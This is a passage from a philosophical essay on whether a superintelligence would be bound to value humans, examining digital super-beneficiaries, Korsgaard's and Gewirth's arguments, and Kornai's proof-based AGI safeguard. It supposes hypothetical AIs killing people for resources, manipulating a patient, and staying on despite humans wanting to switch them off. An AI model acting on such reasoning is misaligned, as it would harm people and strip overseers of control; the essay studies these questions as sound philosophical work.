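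One way is through pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose any chance of reproducing again, while a single meal affects that chance far less. So evolution may have favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. Engineers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, and might build minds that enjoy things as intensely as people suffer under torture.

Cost is another. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then buy

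10 minds × 12 months = 120 months of life

where it now buys one. Someone who cared equally about every month of life, human or digital, would give the energy to the digital minds.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not distinguish a single mind that outweighs a human from a crowd of minds that outweighs humans by numbers. The objection is fair, and the distinction matters for premise 2 because a crowd could outweigh humanity even if each member had the same worth as a human and got no more out of life. Equal worth is therefore not enough to keep humans safe if only the total matters.

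Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism would have us give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Many threshold views, of which Kant's is the best known, rule this out because they give each person rights that nobody may violate for the greater good. But someone can have a right not to be killed without having a right to a large share of the world's resources. If governments paid everyone an equal basic income and digital minds multiplied fast enough, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live on, even though nobody had treated humans as inferior.

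Equal moral worth is also hard to apply when it is unclear how many beings there are. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds "one person, one point" attractive, but he imagines an AI that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. There may be no fact about how many points it should get. If the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had had moral worth, it would have been unclear whether to count them as one being, 10,000 or something in between.

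Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Both sides could do very well, because humans would have as much as they have today once total resources had grown 10,000-fold, and Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to increase wealth by many orders of magnitude. But they defend the compromise mainly as a hedge against moral error and a way to avoid conflict, rather than on the grounds that humans have equal worth as reasoners.

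### A line above us

People generally treat the difference between themselves and animals as a difference in kind. McMahan writes that, judging by their behaviour, most people think they may sacrifice an animal for almost any human interest, including a slightly tastier meal. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) estimate that farming, research and similar industries kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates and trillions of invertebrates each year. They add that people have been slow to accept the evidence that these animals matter, partly because people depend on those industries.

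A superintelligence might likewise draw a line above humans, at some capacity they lack. Schwitzgebel writes that there might be some property Z that gives its owners a higher standing and that we can no more conceive of than a sea turtle could understand cryptocurrency. People can dismiss Z if they think worth depends on one capacity alone, but if they think it depends on several, they have no clear reason to assume that humans have them all.

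Defenders of the shared-reason argument can reply, with good reason, that generality is a natural boundary. A dolphin can probably think about more subjects than a mouse, and some other animal might manage more than a dolphin. But no being can have a wider range than one that can think about any subject. A superintelligence may go faster and further within that range, but it can't extend it. If worth depends on range, the line above animals falls where the range becomes complete, and there can't be a higher line based on range.

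The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, unintentionally shows why this boundary might matter morally. He imagines humans who serve the interests of ants. A fungus is killing the colonies, and the humans understand infectious disease but cannot explain it to the ants. A doctor, by contrast, can explain a fungal infection to a human patient who has never heard of fungi. If humans are general reasoners, a superintelligence could also explain itself to them, given enough time, and ask for their consent. Conitzer would probably be less hopeful, since he expects a superintelligence to have options that human concepts fit poorly, if at all.

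It is harder to show that the boundary is sharp. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* contrasts moral thresholds with the freezing point of water, where natural laws explain why a small change in temperature makes a large difference. Computational universality is sharp in roughly this way, but the chip in a washing machine has it, and we have no moral obligations to the chip. The ability to reason about any subject is a much better candidate for moral importance, but children seem to acquire it gradually.

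Buchanan and others reply that a threshold can be blurred without being arbitrary. We can't say exactly when someone becomes old enough to vote, but three is clearly too young and thirty is clearly old enough. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* objects that the edges of the blurred region are just as hard to justify, and that vagueness is much less tolerable when so much depends on the line. This is a serious problem for beings near the boundary, but it does little to threaten the worth of most adults, who are far from it.

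The paper's own solution is a bigger threat to the shared-reason argument. On this view, crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference to a being's worth, and large differences come mainly from how far the being is above or below it. The paper concludes that nobody can consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons are far superior to animals. Defenders of the argument who want to keep both claims need generality to explain why worth rises sharply at the threshold and then stops rising. If they let distance from the threshold matter instead, a superintelligence could have far greater worth than we do.

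The reply also has a gap, because being able to reason about any subject is not the same as having every capacity that might matter. A general reasoner can think about someone else's grief without feeling it. McMahan's supra-person can't think about more subjects than we can, but she experiences that grief directly, which we can't do. So the natural boundary rules out a higher threshold based on the range of subjects a being can think about, but not one based on another capacity. To close the gap, a defender has to claim that the ability to reason is the only thing that gives a being high moral worth.

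### Humans who are not general reasoners

That claim has a serious drawback, because some humans are not general reasoners. A newborn can't reason about much. McMahan describes some people with severe cognitive disabilities as conscious but with capacities and potential no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals. The philosopher Eva Kittay has questioned what it means to suppose that there are such people, and many people with cognitive disabilities can certainly reason about any subject, if slowly. But it would be surprising if every human being could.

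Most people think that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities have the same worth as anyone else, and that most animals have less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no existing theory fully explains how both can be true. McMahan illustrates the difficulty with organ transplants. Most people think it would be permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human, but nobody suggests killing a human with lower capacities than the chimpanzee's, even to save several people.

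One common response is that infants have the potential to reason. The sleeping man already has the ability and isn't using it, whereas an infant will acquire it in a few years. This potential might well be enough to give most infants equal worth, but not a child who will never acquire the ability. A superintelligence might also be able to give a chimpanzee the ability to reason, so a defender of this response would have to explain why only natural potential counts.

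Others hold that people gain moral status from their ties to those who care for them. *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs* points out that a human with no such ties would then be unprotected, while a great ape that someone had raised and loved would gain as much as a human in the same position. The idea would help even less with a superintelligence, which might have no ties to any human.

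A superintelligence that valued only reasoners might still spare a child too cognitively disabled to reason, for the sake of her parents, who can reason and who love her. But she would matter only because she mattered to them, and if they died, the superintelligence would have no reason left to protect her.

A practical argument for treating every human as if they had full moral worth is that people who tried to sort humans by moral worth would make mistakes and abuse the power. The history of such sorting makes this a very good rule for humans. A superintelligence might reasonably think it could judge moral worth more reliably, and the argument would then give it less reason to be cautious.

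### Feeling and reasoning

Sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pleasure and pain, is the main alternative basis for worth. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that all sentient beings have equal moral status, meaning that comparable interests count equally whoever has them. If a burn hurts a baby as much as it hurts a professor, it is equally bad in both cases. This view protects infants, people with severe cognitive disabilities, great apes and mice, but excludes a brilliant reasoner that feels nothing.

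It is unclear whether a reasoner that feels nothing can be better or worse off. Shulman and Bostrom mention that a digital mind could prefer that there be at least fourteen stars. If it feels nothing, it is hard to see how the stars' existence makes its life go better. But feeling may not be all that matters. If a rival secretly burns a novelist's last manuscript and the novelist dies believing it is safe, she seems to have lost something, though she never feels the loss. A reasoner with plans of its own might lose something in the same way.

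Long and colleagues describe consciousness and "robust agency" as separate ways an AI might come to matter for its own sake, without choosing between them. They argue only that there is a realistic possibility that each is sufficient. Robust agency, as they describe it, involves certain forms of planning, reasoning or choosing actions. An AI might have these without being able to reason about every subject, so if the agency account is right, general reasoning may not be the threshold for moral worth.

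A defender of premise 2 can accept both routes, since under that premise general reasoners have worth but others may have it too. Accepting both is probably the most plausible position, but the two routes may not offer the same protection. Singer's view covers every human who can feel, but stronger or more numerous interests can outweigh theirs. Views based on reason more often include rights that the interests of a larger group can't easily override, but it is hard to extend those rights to newborns.

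Accepting both also weakens the link between a superintelligence's nature and ours. A superintelligence that felt nothing would still share the ability to reason with an adult human, and might recognise the adult's worth by reflecting on its own worth. But it would share neither reasoning nor feeling with a newborn, so it would have to learn in some other way that she matters.

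## Kantian arguments that rational agents must value one another

If a superintelligence shared nothing with people except the ability to reason, it could recognize their moral worth only by reasoning. Kant thought reasoning was enough. In his version of the commitment route, any being that acts for reasons is already committed to morality and only has to work out what that commitment involves.

### A law that is not only for humans

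Kant looked for the basis of moral obligation "simply in concepts of pure reason", in a passage Guyer quotes in *Kant on the Rationality of Morality*. He denied at the start of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that anyone could find that basis in human nature.

Kant thought the moral "must" applies to agents regardless of what they want or feel. "You must take an umbrella," by contrast, applies only to someone who wants to stay dry. If "you must not lie" depended on sympathy in the same way, a man who stopped feeling sympathy would be free to lie. On his view, then, the moral "must" can't depend on anything that some agents have and others lack, which leaves only reason. The moral law would then bind the inhabitants of other planets, about whom Kant had speculated as a young man, and any machine that could act for reasons.

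One of Kant's several versions of the law, the Formula of Humanity, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means" (quoted by Korsgaard in *Fellow Creatures*). Kant used "humanity" to mean our rational nature, roughly the ability to set ends for ourselves. A superintelligence with this ability would have humanity in his sense even if it had never met a human.

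Someone who buys a loaf uses the baker as a means, but not merely as a means, because the baker has agreed to the sale. If the customer gets the loaf by falsely promising to pay tomorrow, he uses the baker merely as a means, since he leaves the baker no chance to agree to what is really happening.

### Korsgaard's argument

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard rebuilt Kant's case for the formula in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), which also includes her critics' comments and her replies. Her argument has four steps.

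1. An agent that can reflect needs reasons in order to act.
2. Its ends are valuable because it has chosen them.
3. So it must value its own rational nature, which does the choosing.
4. So it must value rational nature wherever it is found.

A hungry dog simply eats, but a hungry person can ask whether she should, and wanting to eat doesn't settle that question. Korsgaard thinks people answer such questions by appealing to a "practical identity", a description under which they value themselves, such as mother, nurse or Catholic. Suppose a nurse's alarm goes off at five and she would rather stay in bed. She gets up because her patients need her, and she treats their need as a reason because she is a nurse. But she could give up nursing, which raises the question of why being a nurse should count.

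Korsgaard answers that the nurse needs some identity, because without one she would have no reasons and couldn't act. By taking her job seriously, she is already treating it as important that a creature like her has something to live by. The questions end there because she can't stop being that kind of creature.

Brown, in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, denies that the nurse has to value her rational agency to value being a nurse. He thinks identities like this can give people reasons because acting on them promotes their own well-being and other people's. He adds that even if she must value her agency, the duties that come from it need not override her duties as a parent or a friend.

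Something can also confer value without having it. A referee's decision makes a goal count, but a football fan who cares about goals need not care about referees. Korsgaard could answer that football is only a game, and that if choosers don't matter at all, it is hard to see why anything they choose should. That is a fair answer to someone who already thinks all value comes from choice, but a moral realist who thinks pain is bad whatever anyone chooses will already have rejected step 2.

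Korsgaard acknowledges that the early steps of her argument don't establish morality. She distinguishes the categorical imperative, which tells an agent to act only on a principle it could will as a law, from the moral law, which requires principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. An egoist whose law is to serve her own interests satisfies the categorical imperative but not the moral law. The same is true of someone who makes it a rule to follow whatever desire he has at the moment. The last step of the argument therefore has to get from agency to morality.

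### From my agency to yours

The natural way to take that step is by consistency. If my ability to choose makes my ends matter, and you have the same ability, then your ends matter too. Korsgaard herself thinks this isn't enough. Compare two principles:

(a) Every agent has a reason to protect its own agency.

(b) Every agent has a reason to protect every agent's agency.

Both (a) and (b) are completely general. Someone who accepts (a) and rejects (b) makes no exception for herself, because she grants that everyone else has the same kind of reason she has. Two tennis players in a final each have a reason to win, and each can admit without contradiction that her opponent's reason is as good as her own and still try to beat her. A superintelligence could likewise accept that each human's agency matters to that human but deny that this gives it any reason to protect humans.

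Ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to do whatever is best for herself, has the same structure. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, calls it "a wicked doctrine that is wickedly hard to refute". According to an egoist, the fact that I would suffer is no reason in itself for you not to torture me.

Korsgaard also objects that the argument from consistency, even if it worked, would show that I owe it to myself to treat you well, when it was meant to show that I owe it to you.

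Korsgaard argues that reasons can't be private, and she models her argument on one of Ludwig Wittgenstein's. Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, which he can't describe to anyone in any other way. The man has only his own impression to tell him whether today's sensation is S, so whatever seems right to him will be right. But if he can't misuse the word, he can't use it correctly either, and it means nothing. Korsgaard thinks reasons also require the possibility of error. In her view, having a reason means being under a kind of law, which requires someone to make it and someone who might disobey it. When a person decides what to do, her thinking self makes a law for her acting self. Korsgaard infers that other people can make laws for that person in the same way.

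Her everyday examples are more persuasive than the analogy. If someone calls your name in the street, you can keep walking, but it takes some effort, and you will probably call back that you are late. When a student asks to see a teacher and they agree on three o'clock tomorrow, they seem to reach a single decision together. If reasons were private, each would have to work out alone what suited her and announce the result, and they would meet only if the announcements happened to match.

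Korsgaard's most important example is adapted from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A stranger is tormenting you, and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. Korsgaard says he would not only dislike it but resent it, and would think that his tormentor had an obligation to stop. He would then be assuming that being a person is enough to put others under an obligation, so he must accept that you, who are also a person, can obligate him.

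A reason can be public in the sense that other people can understand it, or in the stronger sense that it is a reason for them too. Wittgenstein's argument supports at most the first. Korsgaard notes that it doesn't rule out a personal language, as long as the speaker could in principle explain it to someone else. It also doesn't seem to rule out personal reasons that other people could understand. For example, a tennis player can know why her opponent wants the next serve to land in without having any reason to want that herself.

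Korsgaard expects an egoist to object that her examples show only that people, as a matter of psychology, easily give way to one another. She replies that someone tormenting you can't hear your words as mere noise, and that in hearing them as words he acknowledges that you are someone. But a fraudster also hears his victim's words as words, and he probably understands her hopes better than most of her friends do, yet he gives those hopes weight only as a guide to what will fool her. And even if people do tend to give way to one another, we can't count on a machine to do the same.

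The appeal to resentment is harder to dismiss. It works on anyone who makes demands on others as a matter of right. If a superintelligence sincerely protested that humans had no right to switch it off, they could ask what gave it rights that they lacked. But it might prefer to stay on without claiming any right to, just as a man with a leaking roof wants the rain to stop without thinking the rain has wronged him. Alan Gewirth tried to rule this out by arguing that every agent must claim rights merely in order to act.

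### The Mafioso

*Reason, Humanity, and the Moral Law* (Cohen 1996), a comment in Korsgaard's book, begins with a puzzle about making laws for oneself. If you made the law, you can hardly deny that it binds you. But you can also repeal it whenever you like, so it is unclear how it could bind you. Korsgaard answers that you can't change your law without changing your mind, and that you need a reason to change your mind. Velleman (2004), in *Willing the Law*, thinks this doesn't help if the agent also makes the principles that determine what counts as a reason. He points out that Korsgaard's fuller account does limit people, because nobody can change their desires and loyalties on the spot. A superintelligence able to rewrite its own code might not have that limit.

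Cohen's best-known objection to Korsgaard is about a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires a killing, he resists the temptation to show mercy and does what he takes to be his duty. He reflects, has a practical identity, and would no longer know who he was if he backed out. So he meets Korsgaard's conditions for having an obligation to commit murder.

Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso has a real obligation to follow his code, because in her theory endorsement creates obligations, and he endorses the code. But she thinks that if he kept asking why strength and honour matter, he would find that they matter only because his own humanity does. Valuing his own humanity would commit him to valuing everyone's, and he would have to leave the Mafia.

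Velleman thinks Korsgaard's reply concedes a lot. On his reading, it is irrational to be a man with the Mafioso's reasons, but when he shoots someone he may be doing what the balance of those reasons supports. He has good reason to become a different sort of person, but that takes time. Velleman considers this an improvement on Kant, since critics can no longer refute the theory by pointing to hardened villains who reason perfectly well. But having reason to reform does not protect the Mafioso's victim, and a superintelligence with a similar identity might have excellent reasons to reform and still act before it had thought them through. Korsgaard's reply also gives no further support to the disputed step, because it assumes that someone who values his own humanity must value everyone's.

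Cohen also doubts that doing wrong threatens anyone's identity. He imagines giving nothing to people dying far away and thinking "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish". Downing discusses this passage in *A Sellarsian ‘Self’ & Kantian Sources of Obligations* and answers that a man who says this ruefully has stepped back from his selfishness and rejected it. That may be true of Cohen, but the answer doesn't apply to an agent that has no regrets.

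Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why a reflective self must base its decisions on general, law-like reasons at all. Korsgaard answers that if my will changed with every new impulse, I would be "just a kind of location where these impulses are at play". This seems right about people. But a machine with one fixed goal would avoid that problem more easily than any human, so the need for general principles does nothing to make it safe.

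Nagel also thinks that obligation doesn't come from identity. Suppose a man dies rather than betray his friends to killers. He might have said that he couldn't live with himself if he betrayed them, but that is because of what would happen to his friends, so explaining his reason by his self-image gets things backwards. This is a convincing description of the man. It also returns us to the discovery route, because the question is now whether a superintelligence would recognise reasons that don't depend on how it thinks of itself.

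### Agency and shmagency

Korsgaard is a constitutivist, meaning she tries to derive what agents ought to do from what it takes to be an agent. The philosopher David Enoch attacked this strategy in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He imagines a "shmagent", which is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever the constitutivist says agency requires. When told that it isn't really acting, the shmagent replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." It is happy as it is, so to show that it is making a mistake, the constitutivist would have to give it a reason to be an agent, which the nature of agency can't supply.

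The usual reply is that nobody can quit agency as they can quit chess, because even asking whether to be an agent means looking for reasons to choose, which is what agents do. A shmagent that argues its case is therefore already an agent.

Enoch thinks this confuses being unable to stop being an agent with having a reason to be a good one. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may not care whether he wins, and being forced to play doesn't mean he should. Paakkunainen (2018) replies in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein also thinks philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where agency's own norm gets its authority.

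Among humans, the constitutivists probably have the stronger argument, because anyone who can ask Enoch's question is already an agent and will remain one. But their reply applies only to beings that ask for reasons to be agents, and something could be extremely powerful without ever asking.

### Does the paperclip maximiser choose its end?

The paperclip maximiser pursues an end very effectively, but Kant's argument is about beings that choose their ends. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, argues that no machine of the present kind chooses its ends. Engineers call a system autonomous if it learns for itself how to act. Such a system may have several incentives, but it can't freely decide which to act on, because it always follows whichever best satisfies the performance measure its programmers gave it. Wright says they can program it to do what is right, but not to choose freely to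 do so because it is right.

If that describes the maximiser, it is very close to a real shmagent. The question of whether to be an agent in Kant's sense never comes up for it, so it doesn't refuse to be one. It can still design factories, predict its opponents' moves and talk them out of interfering, so it loses nothing it cares about.

Wright may be too quick to generalise about machines. People didn't choose their first desires either, and a superintelligence might well be able to examine its own goals. Suppose the maximiser considers whether paperclips are worth making. It needs a law, and it adopts "do whatever leads to the most paperclips". This applies to every situation it will face, so it counts as a law. The maximiser might then accept Korsgaard's step 3 and value its own agency as the source of its reasons. Whether it must also value ours depends on whether reasons are public in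 the stronger sense, and it could answer as the tennis player would.

Korsgaard's remarks about alien scientists suggest another way to extend the Kantian argument to a superintelligence. She reasons that because the aliens do science, they must have asked themselves what they ought to believe, and she concludes that they are rational and social beings who face normative problems like ours. A superintelligence would also have to ask which of its perceptions to trust. But a paperclip maximiser has a reason to question its beliefs, because false ones would lead it to make fewer paperclips, and it has no comparable reason to question its goal.

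A machine might therefore be able to think about any subject, as premise 1 requires, without being the kind of rational agent Kant's argument applies to. Defenders of the commitment route need a stronger version of premise 1, in which humans and a superintelligence both choose their ends.

### Answering to other reasoners

Reza Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) supports something like this stronger premise. Negarestani, a philosopher who draws on Hegel and Wilfrid Sellars, holds that general intelligence is a social achievement. A parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red hasn't asserted anything. To assert that a thing is red, a speaker must accept that the thing is therefore coloured, and be ready to defend or withdraw the claim when someone objects. On this view, a mind can learn to do this only among others who hold it to what it has said. If so, nobody could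 build a solitary general reasoner, because any machine that reasoned generally would already belong to a practice in which reasoners owe one another reasons for their claims.

This may be a good account of how people come to reason, but it has several weaknesses as a reason to expect good treatment. Someone who learned to reason from her parents can later ignore them. A superintelligence running as thousands of copies might meet the social requirement by having them correct one another, without involving humans. Slaveholders understood what the people they enslaved were saying and still felt free to ignore it. An obligation to answer someone also demands much less than an obligation not to kill him. Two mathematicians whose countries are at war can correct each other's proofs while each works on weapons to use against the other's city.

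The philosopher David Roden doubts that all possible minds share our norms. In *Posthuman Life* (2014) he argues that we can't know in advance what every possible agent must be like. One of his examples is a "hyperplastic" agent, which can alter any part of its own body or mind. We can explain people by their beliefs and desires because these are fairly stable. An agent that could rewrite any of them at any moment might find such explanations useless, even for understanding itself, and might have no use for exchanging reasons as we know it. Roden hasn't shown that anyone could build such an agent, but Kantians make a claim about every possible rational agent based on evidence that comes almost entirely from one species.

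### Whether Kant or Hume is right

David Hume, the other main eighteenth-century philosopher in this debate, thought that no one can work out what to want by reason alone. He contrasted belief with desire, as the post on Oxford University Press's blog explains. If my beliefs don't fit the world, I should change my beliefs, but if the world doesn't fit my desires, I should change the world.

Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), points out that the prospects for controlling a superintelligence depend on whether Hume or Kant is right. If Hume is right, a machine's values are independent of its intelligence, so designers may or may not manage to give it good ones. If Kant is right, designers will have less control over its values, but the more rational the machine is, the better its values will be. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence to swindle its customers. On Hume's view it could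 do this extremely well, whereas on Kant's view it would refuse if it were rational enough, and its makers might not be able to change its mind.

Even if Kant is right about every being that chooses its own ends, people might not be safe, because engineers could still build a very powerful machine that doesn't choose its own.

### What Kantian respect would secure

If the argument works and a superintelligence follows the Formula of Humanity, it could not kill the man in the hut for his atoms, because that would use him merely as a means. It could not make up for his death by producing something more valuable. It also could not lie to him or trick him into signing the hut away.

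A Kantian superintelligence would leave humans free to make their own choices. Wright describes a patient who refuses a treatment she needs because she is afraid of the pain. An AI that aimed to satisfy her preferences over her whole life might decide that she "really" wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. A Kantian AI would respect her as a rational agent, so it would accept her refusal and try to help her overcome her fear. This gives people some reason to prefer a Kantian superintelligence if they worry that a kindly one would run their lives for them.

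The protection is less clear if the superintelligence has no use for people. If it covered the Earth with solar panels and the crops failed, it wouldn't be using anyone as a means, since its plan would work just as well without humans. Most Kantians would still condemn this, because it treats people as if they didn't matter. But the ban on using people doesn't answer hard questions about how much harm an agent may cause as a side effect of what it is entitled to do.

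Infants are another difficulty. Korsgaard extends her argument to animals because she thinks that we must value our own animal nature, since our human identity depends on it, and that an animal's cry can give us a reason just as a person's words can. A newborn's cry would presumably do the same. But this argument starts from an animal nature that the listener shares, and a superintelligence has none.

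Kantian respect also includes only a limited duty to help. Velleman explains that Kant derives the rules against lying and breaking promises from the impossibility of everyone doing these things. If everybody made false promises, nobody would believe a promise, so making one would be pointless. A world where nobody helps anyone is possible, but Kant argues that no rational person could will it, because anyone might one day need help. That is true of every human, but a superintelligence might reasonably expect never to need our help, and in that case it is hard to see what would stop it from willing such a world.

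Even if the duty applies, it leaves each agent wide discretion over whom to help and how much. If the man's harvest failed, the superintelligence would have some reason to feed him, but it might already be doing its share of good elsewhere.

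## Gewirth's argument that every agent must grant others rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that reason requires more of agents than Kant believed. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that anyone who acts at all must grant every other agent rights to freedom and well-being, including a right to help. By this argument, if the harvest failed and the man in the hut was starving, a superintelligence would have to feed him unless it had to give up something comparable to do so, and feeding one man would take almost none of its resources.

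Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect "the generic rights of your recipients as well as of yourself". Recipients are the people an agent's actions affect, and generic rights are rights to what any agent needs to act successfully, whatever its goals.

### From acting to claiming rights

The full argument takes 380 pages. The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, who has spent much of his career defending it, condensed it into numbered steps. These are the main ones, with his numbers:

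- (1) I act voluntarily for some purpose.
- (2) That purpose is good, by my own standards.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
- (4) So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
- (5) So I have a claim right to them, even if nobody else does.
- (9) So other agents have a claim right to theirs.
- (13) So every agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

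"Agent" here is short for "prospective purposive agent", a being that acts, or can be expected to act, voluntarily and for a purpose. The word "prospective" means that people who are asleep count as agents, and probably most infants do too. A claim right gives other people a duty. If I have a claim right to my coat, you have a duty not to take it.

The early steps assume very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that "good" in step 2 means only "worth achieving", so a burglar thinks his burglary is good. Freedom is controlling one's own behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and food, then protection from harms such as theft and broken promises, and finally things that increase what an agent can do, such as education and income. A mountaineer and a tomato grower need different equipment, but both must be alive and free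 to achieve much. Machines need different things from people. Beyleveld, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld*, notes that human agents need air of a certain composition and that agents made differently might not.

Gewirth called his method "dialectical" because it concerns what an agent must accept from its own point of view. Someone who books a table for tonight is committed to thinking that the restaurant will be open, whether or not it will be. Gewirth claims that agents are similarly committed to thinking that all agents have rights, and that an agent who denies this contradicts the fact that it is an agent. He doesn't claim to have shown that the rights exist. Because the argument starts from the agent's own judgements about what is worth doing, he avoids deriving an "ought" from an "is". The method also suits the commitment route, since a superintelligence wouldn't have to discover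 any moral facts.

### From "I need this" to "I have a right to it"

Philosophers have mostly been unconvinced. Beyleveld (2011) writes in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* that sceptics generally attack either the step from needing freedom and well-being to having a right to them, or the step from one's own right to everyone's.

Pomona College's teaching handout *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) argues for the first of these moves as follows. Suppose other people have no duty not to interfere with my freedom and well-being. Then they may take both away, so it is permissible for me to lack them. But I have already accepted that I must have them. To avoid the contradiction, I have to hold that other people do have this duty.

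The problem with this argument is its use of "must", which the philosopher Kai Nielsen accused Gewirth of confusing with "ought". A burglar may think that the householder must not wake up, meaning that the burglary will fail if she does, without thinking that she would wrong him by waking. Similarly, if "I must have freedom and well-being" means only that I can't get anything done without them, I can consistently add that no rule forbids anyone to take them. I would then do everything I could to stop people taking them, but I wouldn't think they owed me anything.

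Gewirth could reply that the burglar can give up burglary, whereas nobody can act without needing freedom and well-being. That difference doesn't explain how one agent's need gives another agent a duty. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights*, Gewirth insisted that these "prudential" rights, which an agent claims for the sake of its own purposes, are real claim rights. He argued that "a right" keeps its meaning when people apply it by different criteria, as "good" does. That may show that the idea of a prudential right makes sense, but not that every agent has to use it.

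Beyleveld rejects Nielsen's charge and tries to repair the step. His version assumes less than Korsgaard's argument, because an agent need not value its agency as an end in itself. It only has to accept that it ought to defend its freedom and well-being unless it is willing to damage its ability to act. He then imagines an agent, Albert, who happens to be impartial and treats the needs of another agent, Brenda, as if they were his own. Albert would have to grant Brenda rights to freedom and well-being. Beyleveld infers that Albert's attitude to his own needs must already amount to claiming rights, since impartiality only extends that attitude to Brenda. He thinks this refutes all scepticism about step 5.

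I doubt that impartiality adds so little. If a woman cared about her neighbour's roses exactly as she cares about her own, she would water both gardens, but it wouldn't follow that she thinks her neighbour has a duty to water hers. Likewise, an impartial Albert would have reason to protect Brenda, which looks very much like a duty to her. A partial Albert has reason to protect only himself, and nothing follows from that about what Brenda should do.

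Gewirth's argument still wins converts. The philosopher who wrote *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* had read none of Gewirth's work and found Alasdair MacIntyre's criticisms of it in *After Virtue* convincing. An article by Gregory Walters then persuaded this philosopher that MacIntyre had attacked a position Gewirth didn't hold. After that, the philosopher read *Reason and Morality* and decided that its core argument was right.

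### From my right to everyone's

Suppose Albert does have to claim a right. Gewirth asks what entitles him to it. If Albert answers that he has the right because his name is Albert, he implies that he wouldn't have it if his parents had named him Brian. But he would still be an agent, and by step 5 no agent can deny that it has the right. So he must hold that he has it simply because he is an agent. Brenda is an agent too, so she also has it.

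This reply works quite well against a superintelligence that claims rights because of its intelligence. If a fault made it as slow as a human, it would still be an agent and would still have to claim its rights, so those rights can't come from its intelligence. The reply is weaker against a machine that grants every agent basic rights but claims additional ones for superintelligences.

Critics object that Albert's right at step 5 is only prudential, meaning that he claims it because he needs freedom and well-being for his own purposes. If so, consistency alone doesn't oblige him to respect Brenda's claim, as with Korsgaard's argument. Beyleveld accepts that the argument fails unless an agent's commitments carry over to other agents in the stronger sense. Andrew Chitty argues that they don't, because Albert's rights claim holds only relative to Albert. Beyleveld and Bos dispute this in *The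 Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth’s Argument*.

Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of "prudential". Beyleveld says the word sometimes means that a claim rests on the agent's own needs, and sometimes that nobody has yet shown that the agent must take account of other agents' claims. A claim could rest on Albert's needs and still commit him to respecting Brenda's. That is a fair point, but Gewirth still has to explain why Albert's claim commits him to this.

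*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) argues that prudence requires an agent to identify with the role of an agent in general, which gives it reason to accept that all agents have rights. The argument is more plausible for people than for machines. A student who wants to be a lawyer may want to be a baker in ten years, so she would be wise to protect what she would need under any plan. An agent whose purpose will never change has much less reason to think of itself as an agent in general.

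Gewirth seems to need the right at step 5 to mean two things at once. If it is a real right, which others must respect because its owner is an agent, Albert can hardly deny it to Brenda. But then it is unclear why needing something would commit him to claiming such a right. If it only expresses his interest in being left alone, every agent can claim it, but nobody else has to respect it.

### Squaring the circle

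András Kornai, a researcher at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, saw Gewirth's argument as a possible guarantee against dangerous AI. His *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014) starts from the ancient problem of squaring the circle, which is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians have proved this impossible, so no machine will ever do it, whatever its goals and however cleverly it rewrites its own code. Kornai hoped that a formal proof of Gewirth's principle would constrain machines in the same way. He wrote that such a proof would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for any machine that could reason well enough to follow it.

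Kornai wanted a proof because he thought no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. He estimated that safety from extinction requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best measurements in physics are accurate to about one part in 10¹², which falls short by a factor of 10⁵². He thought ordinary mathematics wasn't reliable enough either, because he knew of three serious errors among at most three million papers in mathematics and physics, a rate of at least one in a million. So he called for a fairly short proof that a computer could check.

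Kornai wanted the principle to provide only the equivalent of a doctor's rule to do no harm. He didn't expect it to make machines work for human benefit, and he accepted that some human values would be lost.

Even if Gewirth's principle were proved, it would not limit a superintelligence in the way the theorem about squaring the circle does. No machine can do what the theorem rules out, but a superintelligence could violate Gewirth's principle by killing the man in the hut for his atoms, and it would get the atoms even though it had contradicted itself. Kornai recognises this problem and calls the pain of contradiction "relatively mild".

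### What the computer checked

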